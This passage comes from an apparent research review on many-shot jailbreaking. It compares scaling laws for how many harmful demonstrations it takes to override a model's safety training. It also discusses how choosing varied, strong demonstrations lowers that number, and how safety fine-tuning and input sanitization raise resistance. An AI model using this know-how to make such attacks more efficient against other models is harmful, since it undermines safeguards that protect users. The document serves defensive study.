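The law of Arora and colleagues instead scales the evidence from every demonstration by the same efficiency coefficient. With two modes, it gives the probability of the next demonstration after n earlier ones as:

(ρ₁ × P₁^(En+1) + ρ₀ × P₀^(En+1)) / (ρ₁ × P₁^(En) + ρ₀ × P₀^(En))

Here ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the priors of the unwanted and wanted modes, and P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities those modes give to a typical demonstration. E is the coefficient, which the paper calls K, though it is unrelated to the floor K of the power law. The result is an average of P₁ and P₀, weighted by how probable each mode has become.

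The log-odds of the unwanted mode grow in a straight line:

log-odds = log(ρ₁/ρ₀) + E × n × log(P₁/P₀)

An efficiency of 0.05 would turn a requirement of six demonstrations into 120, about as many as Claude 2.0 needed for deception.

Efficiency is plausibly low because similar demonstrations repeat much of the same information. But the coefficient is the value that best fits the data, so it doesn't show how much of the inefficiency comes from this repetition. It also only stretches the curve, so it can't turn the exponential decline into a power law.

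Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others: the ordinary power law; the bounded power law, a variant from Anil and colleagues that stays finite without demonstrations; and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. The table shows each law's typical error as a fraction of the average measured probability.

| Law | Synthetic data, all points fitted | Synthetic data, extrapolated | Seven real models |
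|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

Each law was fitted to the first 5% of a curve and used to predict the remaining 95%. The Bayesian law had the lowest extrapolation error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

This result deserves little weight, for two reasons. The synthetic text came from five hidden random processes, with one process per document, which is the kind of mixture the Bayesian law assumes. The result also depends on how the law is simplified. The full law has a separate probability for every pair of processes, and Arora and colleagues set some of these equal to avoid overfitting. Setting different ones equal gave an error of 0.060, hardly better than the power law, and setting none equal gave an error of 0.182, the worst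 of all.

The four laws fit the data from real models almost equally well. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests, and most of the differences between the laws weren't statistically significant. Laws with three or more adjustable constants can all fit the same limited range of data, so a good fit is weak evidence that a law describes the mechanism or will hold for longer prompts.

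### Requests that differ in difficulty

A power law can also arise from averaging. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a similar puzzle in which a model tries each problem many times and succeeds if any attempt works. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the average of this probability over many problems often follows a power law.

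If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across problems, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. As k grows, the easy problems soon contribute almost nothing, and the average increasingly reflects the few problems with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

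They checked this on existing data from language models that attempted 128 mathematics problems and from attacks on several models with 159 harmful requests. Failure rates fell exponentially on individual problems and requests, but the average failure rates mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but its results support the theory. Attacks on it succeeded on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

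That study concerns repeated attempts, not demonstrations, and applying it to demonstrations is an inference. The mathematics carries over easily, though. Suppose the unwanted mode has a prior of one in a million for every request, but the evidence per demonstration varies evenly between 0 and 2 nats from request to request. For any single request the evidence is constant, so the model is an ideal Bayesian learner. Averaging over the requests gives these results:

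| Demonstrations | Average NLL | Average probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 31% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 65% |
| 40 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 80 | 0.61 | 91% |
| 160 | 0.30 | 96% |

Each doubling of the demonstrations halves the average NLL, which therefore follows a power law with an exponent of 1. The log-odds of the average probability also rise more and more slowly, by 0.14 nats per demonstration between 10 and 20 demonstrations but only 0.02 between 40 and 80. The rise in Claude 2.0's rates of deception slowed similarly, so that slowdown doesn't prove that later demonstrations carry less evidence.

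This explanation works only if demonstrations have almost no effect on some requests. If every demonstration provided at least 0.5 nats of evidence for every request, all requests would cross even odds within 28 demonstrations, and the average NLL would then fall exponentially. The explanation also accounts for the shape of the curve better than for the number of demonstrations. In the example, half of the requests cross even odds after 14 demonstrations, so reaching 120 demonstrations would require much weaker evidence on the typical request too.

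An experimenter could test whether unequal difficulty explains the power law by plotting a separate curve for each request. If the individual curves drop sharply and only their average follows a power law, unequal difficulty is the better explanation. If each curve follows a power law, the learning must slow down within single requests. Anil and colleagues fitted power laws to averages over many requests, and Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages, so their fits can't distinguish between these two explanations.

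### Averaging by attention heads

Anil and colleagues suggest that power laws could also come from the way transformers process their prompts. They start with the induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a prompt contains the same sequence twice, an induction head helps the model continue the second copy.

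They analyze a simplified model with three stages:

1. Early layers summarize each demonstration at its last token.
2. One attention head takes the average of these summaries.
3. Later layers combine the average with the final question and produce a reply.

With n randomly chosen demonstrations, the average summary differs from its long-run value by a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/n. Errors in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation, but because the later layers respond nonlinearly to the summary, an average effect proportional to the variance remains. The gap between the expected rate of harmful replies and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

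A second mechanism gives the same exponent. Attention weights must add up to one, and attention heads usually give some weight to the token at the start of the prompt. Suppose this token gets as much weight as 50 demonstrations. With n demonstrations, its share is then 50/(n + 50), which is 98% with one demonstration, 50% with 50 and 20% with 200. The demonstrations can have their full effect only when there are enough of them to make this share small.

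In both versions, more demonstrations only make the average more precise or give it more weight, rather than adding up as evidence does in a Bayesian learner. Whether the model ever switches to the unwanted behavior depends on the limit it approaches as demonstrations increase, so even an unlimited number might not be enough.

Anil and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models use these mechanisms. The simplified model predicts an exponent of 1 everywhere, but on many tasks larger models had larger measured exponents. Arora and colleagues also found that, on real models, curves that level off with both very few and very many demonstrations tended to fit better than the power law, which levels off only with very many. They conclude that the simplified model can't be the real mechanism, although the differences in fit were small. An exponent of 1 wouldn't confirm the model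 either, since unequal requests can produce the same exponent.

A long prompt may also weaken a model's safeguards whatever it contains.

### Do language models update as Bayesians?

Several of these explanations assume that the model is at least roughly a Bayesian learner. Researchers have tested this assumption directly on simpler tasks, where they can calculate the right answer.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a requirement of Bayesian learning called the martingale property. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and then generates more flips. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change a Bayesian learner's prediction. If the share of heads drifts as the model continues, the model isn't updating as a Bayesian.

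The tests covered models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, along with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Most models passed when they continued for 25 flips, though GPT-4 often failed, and more models drifted when they continued for 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, only GPT-3.5 avoided a clear violation in the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases.

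A more relevant finding from the same study is that as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 saw more coin flips, their uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues also compared the models with learners that discount all evidence by a constant factor, as Arora and colleagues' coefficient does. Those learners start with more uncertainty but reduce it at the Bayesian rate, so the models' slower rate is closer to Bigelow and colleagues' equation, in which each new example adds less evidence. However, the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came close to the Bayesian rate, so slow learning isn't a general property of language models. The result also may not carry over to harmful requests, which are very different from coin flips.

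Later results are mixed on how closely language models follow Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones followed the theorem more closely. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested models on biased coins and, judging by their title, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a fairly favorable conclusion. But *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that models updating from their prompts often end up with beliefs that contradict what they have already observed.

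Models can also give evidence in the prompt too much weight relative to their prior beliefs. In a test in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis read 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. Its belief fell to 0.51, whereas an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. If models treated demonstrations of unwanted behavior the same way, they would need fewer than a Bayesian learner would, so non-Bayesian updating doesn't necessarily explain why the measured numbers are so high.

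In the most recent tests, models that reasoned before answering followed Bayes' rule much more closely than models that didn't. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had five models identify animals in 20 questions and classify invented proteins from experimental results. Without reasoning, all five soon departed from Bayes' rule. On the protein task, the newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answers in the simpler protein task, and one stayed mostly consistent over ten questions about animals.

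The models stated these beliefs when asked for probabilities. A model that can apply Bayes' rule in a math problem doesn't necessarily use it when demonstrations influence the tone of its next reply. The results for models without reasoning are probably the better guide to many-shot curves such as Claude 2.0's.

Filbry and colleagues also cite findings that language models weigh evidence by its position in the prompt and are Bayesian only on average over different orderings. Consistent with this, Bigelow and colleagues observed that their equation describes averages over many prompts better than the raw data. A Bayesian formula may therefore predict how many demonstrations are needed on average but not whether a particular prompt will work.

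The theory doesn't settle the question either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that small transformers can match exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but the best-known theorem on the subject applies only to an idealized predictor and doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

### Doubling the starting deficit

The laws differ most in their predictions for behaviors that are harder to bring out. A behavior's starting deficit is how far it is from even odds before any demonstration.

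If each demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, as in Arora and colleagues' law, doubling the deficit doubles the number of demonstrations. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, doubling the deficit multiplies the number by 2^(1/(1−α)). In the power law with no floor, C is the closest equivalent to the deficit, and doubling it multiplies the number by 2^(1/a), where a is the exponent of the power law, not the steering constant.

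The next table applies each law to a behavior that takes 36 demonstrations before the deficit doubles.

| Law | Factor | Demonstrations after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Constant evidence | 2 | 72 |
| Shrinking evidence, α = 0.25 | 2.5 | 91 |
| Shrinking evidence, α = 0.5 | 4 | 144 |
| Shrinking evidence, α = 0.75 | 16 | 576 |
| Power law, a = 0.25 | 16 | 576 |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 4 | 144 |
| Power law, a = 0.75 | 2.5 | 91 |

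The exponents α and a have opposite effects. When α is high, the evidence per demonstration shrinks quickly, so a larger deficit takes many more demonstrations to overcome, whereas when a is high, the NLL falls quickly and the same deficit takes only a few more. The two are easy to confuse because Bigelow and colleagues derive their discount from a power law for the NLL, in which α starts out as the exponent. In their final equation, however, α describes how evidence accumulates, so a value fitted to one law can't be used in the other.

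A developer who found that one behavior takes 36 demonstrations could therefore predict anything from 72 to 576 for a behavior with twice the deficit, depending on the law and its exponent. Measuring the transition points of several behaviors with known deficits would narrow this range much more than another close fit to a single curve.

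## How the choice of demonstrations changes the number

Anil and colleagues drew most of their demonstrations at random from large datasets. According to teaching theory, someone who knows how the learner works could use fewer demonstrations by choosing the ones that best distinguish the target behavior from the alternatives.

In the two-mode formula, a random demonstration adds the average amount of evidence, on average, while the best ones add D_max, the most that any demonstration can carry. Choosing the best ones can therefore divide the number needed by at most D_max over the average. In the earlier example, where rude dialogues carried between 0.5 and 5 nats, four of the strongest were enough, but it would take about seven random ones if the values are spread evenly. The reduction can be larger if the learner considers more than two hypotheses or if random demonstrations repeat one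 another.

### Examples that rule out the rivals

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, describe a teacher who considers what a learner would conclude from each possible set of examples. To convey a hypothesis h, the teacher shows the examples d with this probability:

P_teacher(d | h) = P_learner(h | d)^α / (sum of P_learner(h | d′)^α over all possible d′)

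P_learner(h | d) is the probability that the learner gives h after seeing d. The exponent α, which is unrelated to the α in earlier formulas, sets how selective the teacher is. When α is 0, the teacher picks examples at random. As α grows, the teacher more often picks the examples that convince the learner most.

A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" could show {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. Random draws from the even numbers are equally likely to produce either set, but the first also fits the hypothesis "only the number 2", which a single 18 would rule out. Suppose the learner initially considers that hypothesis and "even numbers up to 250" equally likely. There are 125 even numbers in that range, so each 2 is 125 times as likely under "only the number 2", and three of them reduce the probability of "even numbers" to about one in two million.

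A learner can benefit from deliberately chosen examples without knowing that somebody chose them. Ho and colleagues asked people either to do a task or to demonstrate it to somebody else. The demonstrators took more distinctive routes, and a standard algorithm learned more from those routes even though it treats all behavior as ordinary performance of the task.

A teacher can also do well without inventing any examples. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who receives n random labelled examples and can only choose which ones to pass on. In one case, the learner has to find a threshold between −1 and 1 and places it halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. With all n examples, its error is on the order of 1/n. The teacher instead passes on the pair of one negative and one positive example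 whose midpoint is closest to the true threshold. Having about n²/4 pairs to choose from brings the error down to the order of 1/n². With 1,000 examples, the full set gives an error of roughly a thousandth and the chosen pair roughly a millionth.

This teacher has to know both the true threshold and the learner's rule. If the threshold is 0, the best pair might be −0.6 and 0.6, which gives the exact threshold to a learner that uses the midpoint. From the same pair, a learner that places the threshold at the lowest positive example would be off by 0.6, far worse than if it had seen all 1,000 examples.

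### Selected demonstrations on harmless tasks

Choosing demonstrations carefully helps most when the prompt is short. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 demonstrations, comparing random ones with those most similar to each test question.

The advantage of similar demonstrations was largest on TREC, a test of sorting questions into 50 fine-grained categories. Accuracy hardly changed after 50 similar demonstrations, and 200 random ones still gave lower accuracy, so choosing similar ones reduced the number needed by at least a factor of four. One likely reason is that random demonstrations miss some categories. If all 50 categories were equally common, 50 random demonstrations would miss about 18 of them.

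As the prompt grew, random selection came close to matching similarity-based selection on tests of logical inference, mathematics and tool use. Similarity-based selection adds the most similar demonstrations first, so later ones are less and less relevant.

In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for one fixed set of demonstrations that would work for a whole task. With 4 to 128 demonstrations, their sets beat random ones by an average of 4% on two large open models and about 2% on five closed ones. They argue that methods that score each demonstration separately don't account for redundancy, which matters more as the number of demonstrations grows.

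These are gains in accuracy at a fixed number of demonstrations, on tasks the models could already partly do. Selection might matter more for a strongly suppressed behavior, where the model starts much further from the target.

### Demonstrations from the wrong topic

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with demonstrations on different topics from the final request, which always came from the deception category. Demonstrations from the discrimination category alone didn't make the model comply, but a mix drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception.

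Teaching theory offers an explanation. If all the demonstrations are harmful replies about discrimination, they fit the hypothesis "comply only with requests about discrimination" as well as "comply with everything", no matter how many the prompt contains. Demonstrations on a mixture of topics rule out the narrow hypothesis.

The example of the courteous assistant shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the mode in which the assistant insults everybody has a prior of one in a million, and the mode in which it insults only people who ask about chemistry has a prior of one in 100,000. Each rude dialogue provides 2 nats of evidence against the courteous mode, in favor of any mode that would produce that dialogue. After ten rude dialogues about chemistry, the courteous mode is very unlikely, but the chemistry mode is still ten times as probable as the broad one. The assistant would therefore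 insult somebody who asks about history 9% of the time. If two of the ten dialogues were about other subjects, it would do so 84% of the time.

The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The broad set also contained categories, such as illegal goods, that may be more similar to deception than discrimination is, so similarity could account for part of the difference. The match with the baseline didn't hold in every case. When Anil and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four categories as the target, leaving out the target's own category usually made the demonstrations less effective, though the rate of harmful replies still rose with the number of demonstrations.

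Narrow demonstrations sometimes cause broad misalignment. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, demonstrations of bad financial advice alone made Gemini 3.1 Pro give misaligned answers on many other subjects. On the Bayesian account, that model would have a fairly high prior for a broadly misaligned mode compared with one limited to finance.

### Number, proportion, strength and variety

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, varied the makeup of the demonstrations for seven models that accept both images and text. They extend the two-mode formula to prompts that contain harmful replies as well as refusals:

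log-odds = L₀ + (sum of α) − (sum of β) − (sum of γ)

- L₀ is the prior log-odds of the harmful mode.
- α is the evidence from one harmful demonstration. Stronger demonstrations have a higher α.
- β is the evidence that one refusal provides for the safe mode.
- γ is the redundancy between two harmful demonstrations, added up over all pairs. It is high for two demonstrations from the same category and low for two from different categories.

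The table shows how often three of the models gave harmful replies to requests with images. All the demonstrations were harmful, and they came from four categories unless the table gives another number.

| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 49% | 34% | 39% |
| 8, from one category | 46% | 31% | 31% |
| 8 | 58% | 44% | 47% |
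| 8, from eight categories | 62% | 46% | 49% |
| 12 | 65% | 52% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 50% somewhere between 8 and 12 demonstrations. These low numbers don't apply to ordinary requests. The researchers had altered the final requests to weaken the models' refusals, so the three models started only 1.0 to 1.7 nats from even odds, compared with 13.8 for the courteous assistant.

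Eight demonstrations from a single category were less effective than four from the usual mix of categories in five of the seven models, including all three in the table.

The proportion of harmful demonstrations also mattered. With two harmful demonstrations and six refusals, all seven models stayed within two percentage points of their rate without demonstrations. If we ignore redundancy, the formula implies that six refusals cancel two harmful demonstrations, so each refusal carries about a third as much evidence as a harmful demonstration.

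Stronger demonstrations also raised the rates. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 40% at the weakest setting to 54% at the strongest. This is a less convincing test of α because the researchers altered the final request by the same procedure as the demonstrations, and part of the increase may have come from the request itself.

The evidence per demonstration shrank quickly. In each of the three models, the first four demonstrations raised the log-odds of a harmful reply by about 1 nat, and the last four by only about 0.3. Redundancy among the demonstrations could explain this. A simpler possible cause is that, in this theory, even the harmful mode sometimes refuses, so the rate of harmful replies levels off below 100%.

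The redundancy term can't be right for long prompts if γ stays constant, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations. Suppose each harmful demonstration adds 0.5 nats and each pair subtracts 0.05. The 11th demonstration then has no net effect, and every later one makes a harmful reply less likely. But on Claude 2.0, the rates of harmful replies were still rising at 205 demonstrations.

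### How far the fit confirms the theory

Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes inside one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They recorded its internal states under different sets of demonstrations, compressed them, and fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters. They compared the mixtures using a score that is lower for a closer fit and higher for extra parameters. Two clusters had the lowest score, 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

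This shows that the internal states fall into two groups, but it doesn't show that two modes compete according to Bayes' rule. Prompts full of harmful replies are very different texts from prompts full of refusals, so a model could represent them in separate clusters whatever rule it follows when it replies.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict success rates. They fitted the following equation to some of their measurements and used it to predict the rest:

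log-odds of a harmful reply = a + b × (number of harmful demonstrations) + c × (proportion) + d × (strength) + e × (number of categories)

The predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, which is small given that repeated runs of the same experiment typically varied by one to three points. Within the range tested, the four properties evidently predict the outcome well.

But the equation is an ordinary logistic regression, not the formula that Zhang and colleagues derived. It leaves out the redundancy between pairs and gives every additional category the same effect. It also adds the proportion as a separate term, although in the theory its effect depends on the number of demonstrations. Many other accounts would also predict that harmful replies become more common as each of the four properties increases, and an equation like this could fit them too.

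The fitted constants therefore don't confirm that a model has a prior and adds up evidence. A stronger test would estimate the evidence in each demonstration from the probabilities the model gives to the demonstration's text, then predict the transition point without fitting anything to the success rates. Another would fit the equation to prompts with up to 12 demonstrations and use it to predict the results for 100.

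### Minimal teaching sets for language models

If theorists can calculate the smallest set of examples that teaches an idealized learner, that set might also teach a language model. *Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-3 with harmless concepts, each a short program that turns one string of zeros and ones into another. The researchers chose the smallest set of examples for a learner that always picks the shortest program that fits. They measured a set's size by the total length of its examples, called its teaching size.

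For instance, from one example in which "0" becomes "0", this learner learns to print the first character of any string, because a single instruction does that. A person could just as reasonably conclude that the program copies the whole string or always prints a zero.

GPT-3 often inferred the wrong concept too. Across 300 concepts, its largest version gave the right output for 18% of new strings after the minimal set, 31% after two more examples and 43% after another three. On the simplest programs, its accuracy rose from 37% to 75%. The researchers concluded that the minimal set was rarely sufficient because no system they tested had exactly the preferences that the theory assumed. On average, the 30 people who tried eight of the concepts did worse than GPT-3.

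GPT-3 is long outdated, and newer models would probably recognize more of these patterns. But whatever a model's ability, a set of demonstrations that is minimal for one prior can be too small for another, even if both learners favor simple rules. Wang (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, found that language models do better on concepts with a simpler logical description. A teacher can learn something about the models' preferences from this, but not enough to calculate a minimal set.

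More recently, *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (Ansari, Dutta and Das, 2026) derived exact minimums, again for an idealized learner, for the number of examples needed to teach which items in a set come before which others. To teach the order of ten tasks that form a single sequence, a prompt needs nine examples, one for each pair of neighbors. If the tasks can be done in any order, it needs 90, because it has to show for each task that it needn't come before any of the other nine. If the learner treats the prompt as a complete list of constraints, the sequence still takes nine examples but the unordered tasks take none.

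In this task, random examples do much worse than chosen ones. Four items have 12 possible comparisons, and three well-chosen ones are enough to teach a sequence of four. A learner that has seen 11 random comparisons still can't work out the last one 45% of the time, averaged over all possible orders of the four items.

### Why nobody knows the true minimum

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have computed the smallest set of demonstrations that overrides a trained disposition in a real language model. Any prompt that works gives an upper limit. For example, Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half the time after about eight random demonstrations, so the smallest set for that behavior has at most about eight. Proving that eight is the minimum would require showing that every smaller set fails.

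There are far too many possible sets of demonstrations to test them all. A pool of 100 dialogues contains about 75 million sets of five, which would take more than two years to check at one test per second. Each set can be arranged in 120 orders, and testing every order would take nearly three centuries. Even then, the result would hold only for that pool, and someone could always write a more effective dialogue.

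Faster methods can find good demonstrations, but they don't guarantee that the set they find is the smallest that works. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) tested only the most promising sets, which reduced the number of calls to the model by 87% on harmless tasks without losing accuracy.

Building a set step by step has a similar weakness, even in the classical theory. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) describes concept classes for which a method that adds k examples per round needs at least N rounds, and so at least k × N examples. The size of a set found this way is another upper limit on the number of examples needed.

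Researchers could use a proof instead of testing every set of demonstrations if they knew the model's prior, its rival hypotheses and D_max. But they have only rough estimates of the prior and no useful limit on D_max.

The order of the demonstrations can also matter, though the classical theory treats a teaching set as unordered. Golchin and colleagues cite earlier findings that order can affect the results of short prompts but makes almost no difference in long ones. A minimal set is likely to be short, so a search for one has to take order into account.

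## How safety training and opposing text change the number

Developers can't keep unwanted demonstrations out of a prompt, but they can make a model respond less to them. In the two-mode formula, the number of demonstrations needed is the model's starting deficit divided by the evidence per demonstration. Training can increase the deficit by lowering the prior of the unwanted mode, or it can reduce the evidence from each demonstration. Developers can also add opposing text to the prompt, such as a warning or examples of refusals.

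### Lowering the prior or the evidence

The courteous assistant's insulting mode has a prior probability of one in a million, and each rude dialogue adds 2 nats of evidence for it. The table shows how different kinds of training would change the number of dialogues needed to bring that mode to even odds.

| Effect of training | Deficit (nats) | Evidence per dialogue (nats) | Dialogues needed |
|---|---|---|---|
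| None | 13.8 | 2 | 7 |
| Prior falls to 1 in 10^12 | 27.6 | 2 | 14 |
| Prior falls to 1 in 10^24 | 55.3 | 2 | 28 |
| Evidence falls to a tenth | 13.8 | 0.2 | 70 |
| Evidence falls to a hundredth | 13.8 | 0.02 | 691 |
| Evidence falls to zero | 13.8 | 0 | no number is enough |

Lowering the prior probability of the unwanted behavior only delays an override, because any prior above zero leaves a finite deficit that more dialogues can make up. Reducing the evidence each dialogue provides also only delays it, unless that evidence falls to zero. In that case, the assistant stays polite however many dialogues the prompt contains.

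A long delay may be good enough, since every context window is finite. A window of a million tokens holds 25,000 rude dialogues of 40 tokens each. If each dialogue adds 2 nats of evidence for the assistant's insulting mode, the prior for that mode would have to be about one in 10^21,700 for the assistant to stay polite after all of them. If the prior stayed at one in a million, cutting the evidence to 0.0005 nats per dialogue would also be enough.

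In the power law, the intercept roughly corresponds to the deficit, and the exponent to the speed of learning. The earlier yes-or-no example, with C = 8 and a = 0.5, takes 134 demonstrations to override. Doubling C raises this to 533, while cutting a to 0.1 instead raises it to about 42 billion. If a is zero, demonstrations have no effect on the NLL.

The correspondence isn't exact, though. In the two-mode theory, a lower prior adds the same number of nats to the NLL at every point before the override, which flattens the curve on logarithmic axes. If the NLL of a long reply falls from 120 nats after one demonstration to 100 after 32, the exponent is about 0.053. Adding 13.8 nats throughout reduces the exponent to 0.047, although each demonstration has the same effect as before. A slightly smaller exponent after training is therefore poor evidence that the model learns less from demonstrations.

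### Training that raised only the intercept

Anil and colleagues fitted power laws at several stages of safety training, using Claude models from 2023. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, which means that harmful replies became less likely at the start. Neither reduced the exponent. (One caption in the paper describes the intercept as falling, but the main text describes a rise, which fits the lower probability of harmful replies.)

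Reinforcement learning can also change how confident a model is in general, which could raise the NLL of harmful replies for reasons unrelated to safety. To check this, the researchers divided Claude 2.0's scores by a constant before applying the softmax, which evens out the probabilities. The best constant lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so general overconfidence can't explain most of the rise.

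They then trained models specifically to resist demonstrations. Each training example contained up to 10 demonstrations, with harmless or harmful requests and replies, followed by a final request and a good reply. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept had risen again but the exponent for harmful replies had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result in a smaller model, even when these prompts made up half of the training mix.

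By contrast, demonstrations of good replies stopped making further good replies more likely after enough supervised fine-tuning, because the model already gave such replies without them. The exponent for good replies therefore fell to about zero.

A higher intercept can still be useful, because raising log C by 1 multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by e^(1/a), or about 7.4 if a is 0.5. Anil and colleagues accept that this may protect models with limited context windows, but they note that combining demonstrations with another type of attack can lower the intercept again. They think an effective solution would have to reduce the exponent or raise the floor K, which their training didn't noticeably change. They leave open whether a different kind of training could do either.

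The tests of targeted training measured the NLL of given harmful replies, not how often the model wrote harmful replies itself. That NLL can fall even if the model keeps refusing. An unchanged exponent is therefore weaker evidence that enough demonstrations will eventually override the training for written replies than it would be for yes-or-no answers.

### What training does to the unwanted mode itself

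If training only lowers the prior, the model remains as capable of the unwanted behavior as before. Arora and colleagues tested this with small transformers that had learned to predict text from five hidden random processes. They fine-tuned the models on text from one process, then used demonstrations to make them predict text from the other four again. They fitted their Bayesian law to the results.

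A small amount of supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply toward the favored process and left the model's knowledge of the others largely intact. More fine-tuning also damaged that knowledge. The larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted, but the largest had only 114 million parameters.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO damaged the model's knowledge of all five processes, including the favored one. This is probably because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two replies, which can widen even while both become less likely.

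In the Bayesian law, each demonstration provides evidence equal to E × log(P₁/P₀), where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of a typical demonstration under the unwanted and wanted modes. Training that lowers P₁ reduces this evidence. Suppose E is 1, P₀ is 0.05, and training lowers P₁ from 0.5 to 0.1. The evidence per demonstration then falls from 2.3 nats to 0.7, and overcoming a one-in-a-million prior takes about 20 demonstrations instead of 6. DPO may therefore change both the prior and the evidence. But the Bayesian law and the three competing laws all fitted the curves less well as DPO continued, which makes their constants harder to interpret.

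For a real model, the fitted curves suggest that training mainly changed the prior. In the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the tuned version had lower priors for harmful requests and three undesirable personality traits, but with enough demonstrations the posterior probabilities in both versions leveled off near their maximum. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with pretraining, to change more than the prior. The conclusion that training mainly changed the prior is based on one pair of models and on the constants of a law that fits no better than its non-Bayesian alternatives.

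### Could training make demonstrations more persuasive?

Safety training might even increase the evidence per demonstration. When Wolf and colleagues repeated their measurements on the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B, they estimated a β for both behaviors that was about five times smaller than for the chat version. They conjecture that reinforcement learning makes the unwanted mode less probable but also easier to distinguish from the wanted one.

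The two effects could cancel out. Suppose training lowers the prior of the unwanted mode from one in 100 to one in 10 billion and raises the evidence per sentence from 1 nat to 5. The deficit and the evidence per sentence both grow fivefold, so an override takes five sentences both before and after training.

Safety training could plausibly make each insult stronger evidence for the insulting mode by making the courteous mode less likely to produce insults. If training lowers the probability of a certain insult in the courteous mode from one in 100 to one in 10,000, each use of that insult provides 4.6 more nats of evidence.

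The conjecture remains open. The estimates of β come from fine-tuned stand-ins, and the chat version may simply assign lower probability to any text unlike its own. The training experiments by Anil and colleagues do not clearly support the conjecture, because a large increase in the evidence should have made the curves steeper.

### Training that flattened the curve

Training can reduce the evidence that the unwanted dialogues provide only by making them about as likely under the wanted mode as under the unwanted one. A courteous assistant, for example, could treat the dialogues as text a user pasted in, which reveals little about how the assistant itself behaves.

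Ackerman and Panickssery tried something similar with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each user or assistant turn begins. In input sanitization, the company running the model removes these tokens from user input, so that pasted dialogues look less like the assistant's own earlier turns.

The researchers combined sanitization with fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some of these contained at least eight demonstrations of unwanted behavior, in the standard format or another one, followed by a good reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few exercises in continuing number sequences.

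The table shows the percentage of replies rated appropriate after the longest prompts, averaged over two language-model judges. These prompts had 48 demonstrations, except in the third set of harmful requests, where they had 28.

| Demonstrations | No protection | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4% | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
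| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

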